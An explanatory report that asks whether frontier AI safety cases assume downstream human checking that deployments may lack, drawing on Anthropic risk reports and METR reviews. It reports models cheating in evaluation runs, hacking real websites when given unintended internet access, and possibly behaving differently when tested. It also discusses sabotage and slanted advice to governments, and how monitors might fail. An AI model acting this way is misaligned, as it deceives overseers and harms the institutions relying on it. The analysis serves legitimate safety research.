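# Do AI safety cases assume downstream verification that many deployment settings lack?

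## What is an AI safety case, and what is downstream verification?

A safety case is an organised argument that uses evidence to show why a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft, railways and medical devices. Since 2024, companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, called "frontier" models, have begun to adopt the method. The developer usually writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to release a product. Someone independent then reviews it, and a board or a regulator decides. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the reader presumes the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise. A list of tests passed or standards followed is not enough, because the developer must also explain why those tests and standards make the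 risk acceptable.

A safety case can depend partly on checks by people the developer does not employ. An AI company might judge that a model that sometimes invents facts is safe enough for a newsroom because editors read everything before publication, or for a hospital because a clinician signs each order. This argument depends on the editors and clinicians catching the errors. If they don't, the model may be unsafe there even though its test results are the same.

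### The parts of a safety case

In an example from outside AI, *Towards an Assurance Case Practice for Medical Devices* (Weinstock and Goodenough, 2009) works out part of a safety case for an imaginary infusion pump. An infusion pump moves medicine into a patient's bloodstream at a rate that a nurse keys in. A syringe pump is an infusion pump that does this by pressing the plunger of a syringe.

The top claim is that the pump is safe for use on patients. The argument breaks that claim into smaller ones, mostly one for each hazard, meaning a situation that could lead to harm, such as a wrong dose rate. It keeps dividing them until each is small enough for evidence to settle. For example, pumps run on batteries when a patient walks down the corridor, so one claim is that an alarm goes off between 15 and 10 minutes before the battery dies. The evidence would be results from tests on new and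 worn batteries under different electrical loads.

Good test results don't show whether ten minutes is long enough for somebody to come. That depends on the operating context, the setting in which the argument is supposed to hold. A nurse has to hear the alarm, stop what they are doing and reach the pump in time to plug it in, but if the alarm sounds too early they may ignore it. A warning time that suits an intensive care unit may not suit a long ward with two staff on at night.

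A safety case also contains assumptions. Weinstock and Goodenough state that the pump cannot detect when a doctor has prescribed the wrong drug. They rely much more heavily on the nurse. Their claim that the numbers in the pump match the prescription depends on caregivers double-checking each entry, a second caregiver also verifying it in some settings, and the hospital training and retraining its staff. The manufacturer cannot ensure any of this and has to rely on the hospital.

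The evidence they list for it is a procedures manual, training materials and logs of recent training. This is weaker than the battery tests, because a manual shows that the hospital has a rule and a log shows that nurses attended a course, but neither records how many double checks took place. The example case also includes an error log, which comes closer to measuring this but can contain only the errors that somebody discovered. The chief nurse reviews the log at least monthly and investigates when the error rate passes a set limit.

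A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim in a safety case, such as "This ward has no second nurse after midnight." *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a stricter way of writing safety cases, asks authors to search for defeaters systematically and document the search, partly because people building a case for their own system tend to interpret the evidence in its favour. They then need to answer each defeater with a closer analysis that removes the doubt, or with a change to the system or the case. Under the method in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), if an unanswered defeater leaves a claim without support, every claim above it loses support too, including the top one. The paper has a separate category, "contextual doubt", for doubts about the operating environment and the developer's assumptions about it, which covers the missing second nurse.

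### From reactors to AI models

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), most later adoptions also followed a disaster. Offshore oil and gas adopted them after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment, and high-rise housing after 72 people died in the Grenfell Tower fire in 2017. Regulators were moving from prescribing designs to setting goals and leaving the operator to show that it had met them, on the theory that in a fast-changing industry the people who build a system know more about it than a rulebook can contain.

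This approach appealed to people worried about AI. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer might argue that an advanced AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In the same year, the UK government's AI Security Institute began a research programme on safety cases. Its researchers' *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) gives a pattern for arguing about a model's ability to carry out cyber-attacks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote safety cases into their safety policies. By September 2026, OpenAI wanted structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) could continue. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

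Safety cases have both old and new critics. Habli and colleagues favour the method but concede that industries adopted it because it looked sensible, without robust evidence that it works. They also cite the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which showed how a safety case can become mere paperwork. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI safety cases mostly argue, at the moment of release, that testers found nothing wrong, whereas aerospace engineers build the argument from the first design decisions until the system is retired. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that anyone yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, and expects weak cases to serve as a stamp of approval. These objections are mainly about what developers do and can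 show, and the part of the argument that concerns everyone else has received less attention.

### Which arguments depend on the setting

Clymer and colleagues sort AI safety arguments into four kinds:

- **Inability:** the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power.
- **Control:** the model might be able to cause the harm, but safeguards around it prevent this.
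- **Trustworthiness:** the model could cause the harm, but it reliably behaves as intended.
- **Deference:** credible AI advisers, at least as reliable as human decision-makers, vouch that the model is safe. This one is for much more powerful systems.

An inability argument depends least on the deployment setting because it is meant to hold in every setting. But it expires. In a sketch by Buhl, Sett and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of improvement from better prompting and surrounding software, and must write a new case once that allowance runs out. The argument also covers only catastrophes. In the same sketch, the limit of acceptable risk is a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more. A model could easily stay within that limit and still make everyday mistakes, such as getting a child's dose wrong.

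Control arguments depend entirely on the deployment setting, because the safeguards are part of it. If a developer relies on monitoring to stop a model from helping to build a weapon, it matters who does the monitoring and whether they keep doing it. Trustworthiness arguments depend on the setting less obviously. Developers observe good behaviour in tests, but conditions differ in public use, where users may collectively put far more effort into getting round a model's rules than the testers did. Deference arguments have the same weakness, because someone must first show that the advisers are trustworthy.

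Clymer and colleagues include a step where developers justify their claims about the deployment setting, whatever kind of argument they choose. One example of such a claim is that "companies with fine-tuning access will follow the terms of service". Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. The claim is a prediction about how other firms will behave, and test results from the model can't support it.

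### Upstream and downstream safety

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes between assessing a model and assessing its use. In the paper's terms, upstream safety concerns the model apart from any particular application, including what it is capable of, whether it might evade human control, and whether it will explain how to make a bomb. Downstream safety is the older engineering practice of assessing a whole system in the place where it will work. The paper's example is a humanoid robot, which may need different controls in different settings. In a care home, it moves among frail people who may lurch without warning, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people at risk are probably the maintenance crew, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

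Engineers sometimes assess a part without knowing where it will be used. One of the three advised on an electric motor that might drive each wheel of a car or only the rear axle, and they report that covering all possible uses was harder than analysing one actual design. A general-purpose AI model has far more possible uses than a motor.

McDermid and colleagues also compare failure rates. Safety engineers may aim for at most one dangerous failure per million operations or hours, while tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its own safeguards, show success rates in the tens of percent. McDermid and colleagues stop short of calling such a rate unacceptable, because that depends on the context of use. A high error rate can be tolerable if, for example, a person reliably catches the errors. Habli and colleagues observe that partial automation has so far generally assumed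 human oversight as a central safeguard. They add that oversight can fail for reasons unrelated to the software, for instance where staff do not feel safe disagreeing with the machine.

Safety engineers decide whether that person belongs to the system or to its surroundings by drawing a system boundary. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) says this boundary usually encloses what the designer controls. If it is too tight, the argument leaves out some risks, and if it is too wide, the designer has to answer for things it cannot change. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* draws a wide boundary that includes the patient, the user and the clinical setting, and it asks for a safety case that covers the conditions of use. A pump maker can describe those conditions, but a company that sells one AI model to newsrooms, law firms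 and ministries in a hundred countries would struggle to do so.

### Downstream verification and its three parts

In this report, "upstream" refers to what the developer does, and "downstream" to what deployers, users, professionals and public bodies do after the model leaves the developer. Downstream verification means that someone other than the developer checks a model's outputs or actions in time to prevent harm. Examples include an editor reading an AI draft before printing it and a benefits officer examining an AI recommendation before stopping a payment. The term does not cover the developer's own contractors reviewing conversations that a filter has flagged, because they work upstream, or an inquiry that finds the error a year later, because that is too late to prevent the harm.

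The ability to do this checking is verification capacity. It has three parts:

- **Coverage:** the share of outputs that anyone competent examines.
- **Detection:** the share of the errors in those examined outputs that the reviewer notices.
- **Correction:** the share of noticed errors that someone stops or repairs before they do harm.

If errors are as common in the outputs nobody reads as in the ones somebody does, the share of errors stopped is simply

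coverage × detection × correction.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 errors, and reviewers examine half of its output, which contains 500 of the errors. They notice 60% of these, or 300, and stop 90% of the errors they notice, or 270. The other 730 get through, even though none of the three rates looks very bad on its own.

They can also fail separately. In the pump example, a ward that skips the double check on busy nights loses coverage. A nurse who glances at the screen and misses a misplaced decimal point has checked the entry but not detected the error. A nurse who notices the error only after the drug has gone in has detected it too late to correct it.

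### Stated, implied and passed on

Developers can rely on downstream verification more or less openly, and three labels help to tell the cases apart.

An assumption is **stated** when the safety case specifies the checking it needs. Weinstock and Goodenough list the nurse's double check separately in their argument, so a reviewer can ask for better evidence for it than a manual.

An assumption is **implied** when the text doesn't mention checking but the conclusion depends on it. Suppose the pump's manufacturer had stated only the battery requirement, that an alarm must sound at least ten minutes before the battery runs out, and had shown by tests that the pump met it. The argument would look complete, but it would leave out the assumption that someone will hear the alarm. An implied assumption is harder to challenge because the reviewer has to notice that it is missing.

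A duty is **passed on** when a contract, licence or usage policy makes the customer responsible for the checking, much as makers of industrial components sell them with conditions of use. This may settle who is to blame if something goes wrong, but it is weak evidence that the checking happens, because signing does not give the customer any reviewers. A developer can pass on a duty and also state in its safety case that customers will carry it out. Clymer and colleagues give a terms-of-service example of this, and they rightly treat it as a claim that needs justifying.

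Reading published AI safety cases can show what downstream verification they assume, openly or implicitly, but not whether it exists where the system is deployed. That depends on how many outputs people there read, how many errors they notice, and whether they have the time and authority to act. Where a public body does the checking, it also depends on state capability, the ability of public organisations to do in practice what their laws and policies say. Finding out requires measurement in settings such as hospitals, newsrooms and ministries.

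## Where do published AI safety arguments rely on people downstream?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published one of the most open examples of such an argument. In the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), the company assesses how likely its models, chiefly Claude Opus 4.6, are to contribute to a catastrophe. The report is much like a safety case for the claim that this risk is low.

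Most of the argument doesn't depend on anyone outside the company. To stop people from using Claude to make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic relies on filters that screen conversations as they happen, rewards for anyone who finds a way past them, and its own vetting of customers who want an exemption. On automated research, where AI might speed up technical progress enough to upset the balance of power, Anthropic makes an inability argument, which is that the model can't yet do enough of the work. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, thought the February report did not adequately support this argument. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but considered it plausible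 that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If inability arguments keep weakening, developers will have to rely more on safeguards around the model.

Anthropic's argument about sabotage relies partly on people downstream. It defines sabotage as a model inside a powerful organisation using its access to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The model might be pursuing a goal of its own, or it might make an innocent mistake where mistakes matter a great deal. Anthropic says the likelihood of sabotage depends on what models can do and how people use them. Serious sabotage would be very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people always reviewed their work closely, but "highly plausible" if models routinely did significant technical work with very little oversight.

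Anthropic then describes eight pathways to sabotage. Six concern its own research and systems, pathway 7 concerns other AI developers that use Claude, and pathway 8 concerns major governments. For each pathway, Anthropic lists the factors that reduce the risk and rates them strong, moderate or weak, according to how much they add to its confidence.

### What Anthropic's own oversight consists of

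Inside Anthropic, both people and software monitor the model. Employees report odd behaviour through the app and in chat channels. In February, an older Claude model was screening at least a tenth of the prompts from most internal users of Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Other software blocked some risky actions, and a person had to review code before it entered a shared codebase. Anthropic acknowledges that even here it had put only modest effort into finding out how reliably staff report bad behaviour, and had not tested its automatic monitors end to end.

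For outside users of Claude, Anthropic had no monitoring aimed at sabotage, only ordinary channels for users and researchers who chose to report a problem. It also knew less about how outside users used the model, although it expected substantial use by governments, large technology companies and some rival AI developers.

### Staff at other AI developers

Anthropic gives three reasons for thinking that Claude is unlikely to sabotage research at another AI company. One is evidence that the model has no consistent inclination to do so, which it rates moderate. Part of this evidence is a few "very lightweight" tests of how the model behaves when it works for other developers. (In these audits, models tended to take a more positive view of Anthropic and its leaders than of rival companies, though not to the point of sabotage.)

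Anthropic also counts on the other company's staff to notice problems. It concedes that it can't monitor other organisations nearly as well as its own, but thinks that steps towards a catastrophe would have "a fairly good chance of being detected by their operators". The operators might read the model's written reasoning, or notice it doing something clumsy or inexplicable. Anthropic states this assumption of downstream verification explicitly and rates it moderate.

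That rating looks generous. Anthropic's own monitoring gets the same rating on pathway 2, targeted sabotage of its safety research, where it cites automatic screening, code review and researchers who watch the model work. The ratings measure how much a factor adds on a particular pathway, so they are not directly comparable across pathways. Even so, Anthropic describes its own checks in detail but gives no figures for other companies' checks, such as how many people read the model's reasoning or how often they would recognise a problem if they saw one. Anthropic redacted some of its text on this pathway to protect intellectual property, but the redacted text probably doesn't contain the missing evidence. METR read the unredacted sabotage report, which is nearly identical to this part of the Risk Report, and thought that publishing the redacted passages would not have told the public much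 more about the risk.

Anthropic's reasons for expecting operators to notice something wrong are mostly about the model: Claude tends to write down what it is thinking, and it isn't skilled enough to cause serious trouble without looking clumsy. A more capable model might be less clumsy, and operators who checked as carefully as before would then catch less.

Problems also take longer to correct outside Anthropic. If Anthropic's own staff found a handful of clear attempts at sabotage, the company could pull the model from important work, modify it heavily or monitor it much more closely. An engineer at another firm would first have to recognise that the odd behaviour was more than an ordinary bug. The engineer could stop the damage at that firm, but Anthropic could fix the model for everyone else only if somebody reported the incident. A competitor might be reluctant to report it if doing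 so revealed something about its own research.

Anthropic's remaining reason is its terms of service, which forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing frontier models. It thinks this probably prevents at least large, long-running projects. But it says that privacy limits enforcement, and it rates the factor weak. The terms pass a duty on to customers, but that duty is to refrain from something, not to check anything. The low rating seems right because Anthropic can only partly enforce the rule.

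### Officials in major governments

In governments, Anthropic is mainly concerned about "decision sabotage", in which a model shapes the information that reaches important decision-makers to serve its own interests. For example, if a ministry used Claude to summarise two thousand responses to a public consultation, a summary that consistently underplayed one side's arguments could influence the minister without containing a false sentence. Anthropic believes that governments account for a large majority of the sabotage risk outside frontier AI developers.

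Anthropic again expects operators to have a fairly good chance of noticing. The wording is almost identical to its wording for other AI developers, except that it calls the model's "recommendations" clumsy rather than its "actions". This time, however, Anthropic rates the factor weak.

Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps it thinks bad advice is harder to spot than bad code, which can crash or fail a test. An official would have to read the two thousand consultation responses to notice a slanted summary, and the ministry bought the model to avoid reading them. Or Anthropic may have needed this factor less because it had a stronger one. It rates the model's lack of inclination to sabotage as strong evidence here, and finds it "largely sufficient to rule out risk". Steering a government would take many small interventions in different contexts, and Anthropic would expect a model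 with a consistent goal of that kind to have shown it in tests.

Anthropic acknowledges that it sees little of what governments do with Claude, and that this makes it harder to build realistic pre-release tests for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours an adversary might plant in a model. It separately tested Claude Gov, a version of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, adjusted to refuse less often in classified work. This version cooperated significantly more often with tasks that would ordinarily count as misuse, sometimes beyond what Anthropic had intended. Its scores for deception and sabotage hardly changed, and Anthropic saw no specific reason for concern about sabotage. The tests didn't measure whether anyone in a ministry would notice if the model went wrong.

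The other factor is caution. Anthropic expects governments to use its models in more limited ways than it does itself, because legislatures and similar bodies are slow to adopt new technology and AI does not have a reputation for being highly reliable. It rates this factor as moderate, higher than checking. This is also an assumption about people downstream, but it concerns how much they rely on the model rather than how well they review it. It could stop being true quite quickly, because the models' reputation will probably improve as they do, which will give officials more reason to rely on them.

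Anthropic does plan for that possibility. It lists the "load-bearing" claims that its conclusion depends on and gives an example of what would cast doubt on each. One claim begins "No major world government relies heavily on a Claude model" and specifies the kind of reliance that would let the model heavily influence high-stakes decisions. Credible evidence that a government relied on any company's language model in this way would undermine the claim, provided that the government also used Claude. Including other companies' models is sensible because a government that depends on one model could easily come to depend on another.

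But somebody has to find the evidence, and Anthropic does not name anyone whose job is to look for it. The company also says it has a limited view of government use. An official may not think of a summarising tool as influencing decisions at all. The claim therefore implicitly assumes that news of heavy reliance will reach the company.

Anthropic sets a more demanding condition for its own safety and security research. The relevant claim comes into doubt if a model does nearly all of the important work in some critical function and no human experts review that work deeply enough to spot serious problems "sufficiently often". This condition concerns coverage and detection, though it sets no numerical threshold. There is no equivalent for officials who read a model's advice.

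### What changed in August

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers newer models, including Mythos 5 and an internal one called Model 2. It lists the same eight pathways, slightly reworded, but the argument is now a set of numbered claims about misalignment. Misalignment roughly means a model acting in ways its makers would find clearly objectionable. Claim 5 covers the harm that might result from misalignment Anthropic already knows about, or from misalignment that appears only in particular situations.

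For most threats arising from use inside the company, Anthropic claims that catastrophic harm of this kind is "likely to be mitigated". Claim 5.4, which covers external use, is weaker, saying that such harm is "unlikely compared with internal usage, and somewhat likely to be mitigated". Anthropic argues that external use is likely to be lower in volume and more conservative, so there are fewer chances for something to go badly wrong. Mitigation requires someone to notice and act, but the claim doesn't specify who.

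The argument about internal use follows steps much like coverage, detection and correction. A misaligned model would probably have to try more than once, many of its attempts would fall in places that Anthropic monitors, and staff would probably detect at least one and intervene. Anthropic spends about six pages on this argument, plus an appendix of at least seven pages on how internal monitoring works, but only about one page on Claim 5.4. Some of this imbalance is reasonable, because Anthropic thinks that more of the risk lies inside the company and it knows far more about what happens there. Still, readers have little information about the external checks, while they can examine the internal ones in some detail.

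Anthropic also raised its overall rating for this category of risk from "very low" to "low", partly because of recent cybersecurity incidents. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, leans towards "medium" and doubts that the company would notice a misaligned model as reliably as claim 5 suggests. One reason is an evaluation at Anthropic in which the model had unintended access to the open internet across 141,006 runs and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only through a large retrospective review, which it began after a separate incident at OpenAI.

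This happened during testing rather than ordinary use by customers. But Anthropic had the logs, the expertise and a strong interest in finding the problem, and it still needed a special search to discover it. A customer will usually have less of all three. The customer's staff therefore seem unlikely to have a fairly good chance of noticing something subtler, unless they have some advantage that Anthropic lacks. They might have one in their own field. A tax official, for example, will probably spot a strange tax ruling sooner than an AI researcher would. But Anthropic doesn't make this argument, which would need its own evidence.

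In February, Anthropic included innocent mistakes in high-stakes settings among the possible causes of sabotage. According to thezvi, the August report explicitly excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. When editors, clinicians and benefits officers check a model's work, they spend most of their time looking for honest mistakes.

### What METR made of these arguments

METR reviewed the standalone form of the February argument in *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers agree with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe through Opus 4.6's misaligned actions is very low but not negligible. They also agree about other AI developers and mostly agree about governments.

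On the pathway involving governments, METR mainly doubts that the model lacks the inclination to sabotage, the only factor there that Anthropic rates strong. METR thinks the tests behind this rating were not sensitive enough, partly because a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. METR was also concerned by cheating it found while measuring how long a task each model could complete. Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs, compared with five for its predecessor, although METR had not set up or checked the two sets of runs in the same way. If the evidence about the model is weaker than Anthropic thought, the case depends more on governments being cautious and officials noticing problems.

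METR wants Anthropic to add a load-bearing claim that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale. A version of this claim appeared in Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report. METR worries that Claude might have greater opportunities for sabotage at a company with less thorough safeguards, and it thinks the case on this pathway would be substantially weaker if the claim turned out to be false. Without the claim, Anthropic gives little weight to governments detecting problems and more to other AI developers doing so, yet it has a load-bearing claim about how far governments rely on the model and none about other developers.

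METR found a related problem in an earlier draft. Anthropic had argued that if material that could cause misalignment spread to hundreds of copies of the model over a few days, a human operator would probably come across it. METR accepted this argument for deployments inside Anthropic but not for external ones, where it thought Anthropic was simply assuming the problem would not arise. METR classed the objection as minor and dropped it after Anthropic revised the report. The February Risk Report limits the argument to deployments with safeguards similar to Anthropic's own.

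The review also relies on people downstream. METR says it is more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks with no major incidents. This is useful evidence about harm that anyone would notice, such as a large cyber-attack, but much weaker evidence about slanted advice, because a lack of reports means little unless people were checking. METR recommends that Anthropic test its own monitoring and code review more aggressively, and extend its automatic screening from a tenth of prompts to nearly all of them. (By August, according to thezvi, one monitor covered all the traffic containing written reasoning from the most common internal coding set-ups.) METR's recommendations do not include gathering evidence about how well customers detect problems.

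The August argument got a lighter review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. The reviewers could use the internal report to test whether the argument about external use was coherent, but they would have needed evidence from customers to find out whether customers notice errors.

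### Rules that require a professional to check

None of this covers an editor looking for invented facts or a doctor checking a dose. Anthropic limits its risk reports to catastrophes and refers readers to its Usage Policy and other research for its work on other harms. AI companies refer most plainly to downstream checks for ordinary errors in their usage policies, which make those checks the customer's duty.

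Anthropic's Usage Policy, in the version that took effect in September 2025, sets extra requirements for high-risk uses. If a business uses Claude to advise consumers or make decisions about them in a field such as law, healthcare, insurance, finance, employment or housing, a professional qualified in that field must review the output before the business sends it out or makes the decision final. The business must also tell people that it is using AI. The same requirements cover publishers that use Claude to generate and publish journalism automatically. They apply to output that reaches consumers, not to dealings between businesses.

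OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers from using its models to give tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. They also forbid automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas such as medicine, credit, law enforcement and essential government services.

These rules are reasonable, and some customers surely follow them carefully, but a developer can see, at most, what passes through its own systems. If a law firm generates a letter with Claude and emails it to a client five minutes later, Anthropic's records don't show whether a solicitor read it in between. Neither policy specifies how long a review should take or what share of errors it should catch, or requires customers to send back records of what their reviewers found. The companies can suspend a customer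 who breaks the rules, but only after they learn about it, most likely from a complaint once the harm is done.

The rules are also vague about what counts as "review". A radiologist could satisfy them by studying the scan before opening the AI's report or, on a generous reading, by just opening the report and clicking "approve". The policy is no better evidence of checking than the procedures manual in the infusion pump example.

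### How openly the assumptions appear

Anthropic is open about relying on people downstream. It names the operators, concedes that it can see little of their work and, for governments, gives their checking the lowest of its three ratings. Most of what it omits is evidence, such as how many of the model's outputs those operators read. The usage policies are just as open about who should do the checking, but they are rules, not arguments, so the companies don't have to show that the checking works. In the table, "weight given" uses each organisation's own rating or wording where available.

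| Document | Who is assumed to notice or check | Label | Weight given | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026, other AI developers | Staff who operate Claude there | Stated | Moderate | Claude's reasoning is readable and its harmful actions would look clumsy; no data on the staff |
| Anthropic, February 2026, terms of service | Customers, who must not build competing models | Passed on | Weak | The contract; privacy limits enforcement |
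| Anthropic, February 2026, major governments | Officials who operate Claude | Stated | Weak | Much the same as for other developers |
| Anthropic, February 2026, claim that no major government relies heavily on Claude | Whoever would tell Anthropic that reliance had grown | Implied | Load-bearing | Governments adopt new technology cautiously |
| Anthropic, August 2026, claim 5.4 | Not named in the claim | Implied | "Somewhat likely" to be mitigated | External use is probably smaller and more conservative |
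| METR, review of the sabotage report | Users and the public, who would notice a major incident | Implied | METR would be less confident without it | Weeks of public use without a major incident |
| Anthropic's Usage Policy, September 2025 | Qualified professionals | Passed on | No rating | The rule itself |
| OpenAI's usage policies, October 2025 | Licensed professionals and human reviewers | Passed on | No rating | The rule itself |

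## How much of the remaining risk depends on downstream checking?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI puts a number on how many errors it expects people downstream to catch. Without one, it's hard to tell how much worse things would be if those people caught fewer. A rough formula helps, at least for mistakes that are common enough to count:

uncaught errors = N × p × (1 − c × s × a)

If a model produces N outputs in a month and a share p of them contain a serious error, it makes N × p serious errors. Someone stops a share c × s × a of those errors, where c is coverage, s is detection and a is correction.

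Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, use nearly the same formula for a worker who handles every output but may not examine it carefully. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) have already put rough numbers into a safety case, using a model less crude than the formula above. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, they estimate how far safeguards would slow down an attacker and how much harm that would prevent. They list their assumptions, admit that some are false and call the result a "toy model", but think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none.

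### Two settings

Suppose a model produces 100,000 outputs a month and 2,000 of them (2%) contain a serious error. If people downstream catch 95% of these errors, as the developer's safety case assumes, 100 will get through.

Suppose two customers use the model in different settings. Setting A could be a well-staffed hospital group, and setting B could be a small ministry whose officials have time to read a fifth of what the model writes. The rates below are invented.

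| | Coverage | Detection | Correction | Share of errors stopped | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case | not specified | not specified | not specified | 95% | 100 |
| Setting A | 95% | 70% | 95% | 63% | about 737 |
| Setting B | 20% | 50% | 60% | 6% | 1,880 |

Checking in Setting A is careful but still lets through seven times as many errors as assumed in the safety case, and checking in Setting B makes almost no difference. Stopping 95% of errors is very hard because, if the three rates were equal, each would have to be above 98%.

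The more errors a safety case expects people to catch, the more it matters if they don't. If it assumes that they catch half and in fact nobody checks, twice as many errors get through as expected. If it assumes 95%, twenty times as many do.

Setting B would do as well as setting A if the model's error rate were about 0.78% instead of 2%. To get setting B down to the 100 errors in the safety case, the rate would have to be about 0.11%. So the same test results could justify using the model in one setting but not the other.

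The error rate is itself uncertain, because errors have to be found before they can be counted. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a five-country study in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written clinical notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The true rate could be either figure or neither. But a developer who takes p from the clinicians' count leaves out the errors that clinicians miss, which are the ones most likely to get through later.

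### What the multiplication assumes

Multiplying the three rates assumes that errors are spread evenly across outputs, but staff who know where the model tends to go wrong can choose to read those outputs. If the fifth of outputs that officials in setting B chose to read contained half the errors, 1,700 errors would get through instead of 1,880.

Accuracy alone doesn't determine how much checking a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

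The formula also uses a single detection rate, though some kinds of error are much harder to notice than others. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes this point about legal drafting. A lawyer can catch an invented citation by looking it up, but can find a missing precedent only by redoing the research, because nothing in the draft points to the gap. If the lawyer catches nearly all the invented citations and almost none of the omissions, as might happen, an average detection rate of 70% describes neither. If the next model invents fewer citations but overlooks just as many important precedents, the detection rate will fall along with the error rate.

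Whether someone can correct an error in time depends on how quickly harm follows. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues give their hypothetical developer a month to respond when someone finds a way past the safeguards, because in their simulation the risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable limit. A nurse who notices a wrong dose may have only seconds to prevent harm.

Even when there is time, people don't always manage to fix the errors they find. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of American food benefits, separates the chance that AI flags a payment error from the chance that a caseworker corrects it. In the simulation, 21 jurisdictions reached the target by reviewing flagged cases alone when caseworkers corrected all the real errors AI had flagged, but only 17 did when caseworkers corrected 60% of them. Failed corrections also took up staff time.

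### When there is too much to read

Reviewers can examine only so many outputs in a month. If that number is K, coverage can't be higher than K divided by N:

c = min(1, K/N)

In setting A, K is 95,000. Suppose the hospital group doubles its use of the model but hires no more reviewers, while the model's error rate and the share of errors that reviewers catch in the work they check stay the same. Coverage falls from 95% to 47.5%, and uncaught errors rise from about 737 to about 2,737, because the model makes 2,000 more errors and the reviewers still catch only 1,263.

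Reviewers could try to read everything in half the time, but they would probably notice less. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

Workloads can also rise faster than an institution can hire. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Naito calculates that if review work grows by 30% a year, a one-time doubling of capacity delays overload by only 2.6 years.

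Naito limits this argument to places where anyone can submit work, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. A hospital has more control, since it can't have more diagnoses than patients. But it can still find new uses for the model, and coverage measured in a small pilot is weak evidence of coverage once every department has access.

### When the checker shares the model's blind spots

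Reviewers short of time may ask an AI model to do the checking, perhaps the same model that wrote the output. This risks what engineers call a common-mode failure, in which two parts of a system fail in the same way at the same time. McDermid and colleagues point out that two models trained on the same data probably have similar limitations.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often models make the same mistakes when judging which of two responses is better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, each judged correctly 91–93% of the time. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their mistakes were independent. On those figures, a second model would catch only about 40% of the first one's mistakes, compared with about 92% if their mistakes were independent.

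Adding more judges doesn't help much. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine leading models from seven families and found that together they provided about as much information as two independent judges. Hossain and colleagues found that strong models shared far fewer errors with weaker, openly available models. But the weaker models also made more errors, and a mixed panel of eleven was right slightly less often than the three strong models alone.

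Suppose the reviewers in setting A begin to rely on the same model to find mistakes, and the model misses half of its own errors. Detection falls from 70% to 35%, and about 1,368 errors get through instead of 737. The hospital group might not notice the drop. If it tested the new arrangement only on errors the model can recognise, it would still measure a 70% detection rate.

The same check would improve setting B. An AI model could read everything, raising coverage from 20% to 100%. Even with detection at 35%, uncaught errors would fall from 1,880 to 1,580, as long as the officials could still correct 60% of a much larger number of flagged errors. An AI checker can therefore be worth having where people check very little, but a safety case shouldn't count it as an independent reviewer.

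### When errors become rare

When a model improves and its errors become rarer, its reviewers can miss a larger share of them. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in visual search tasks, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the first experiment on it by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

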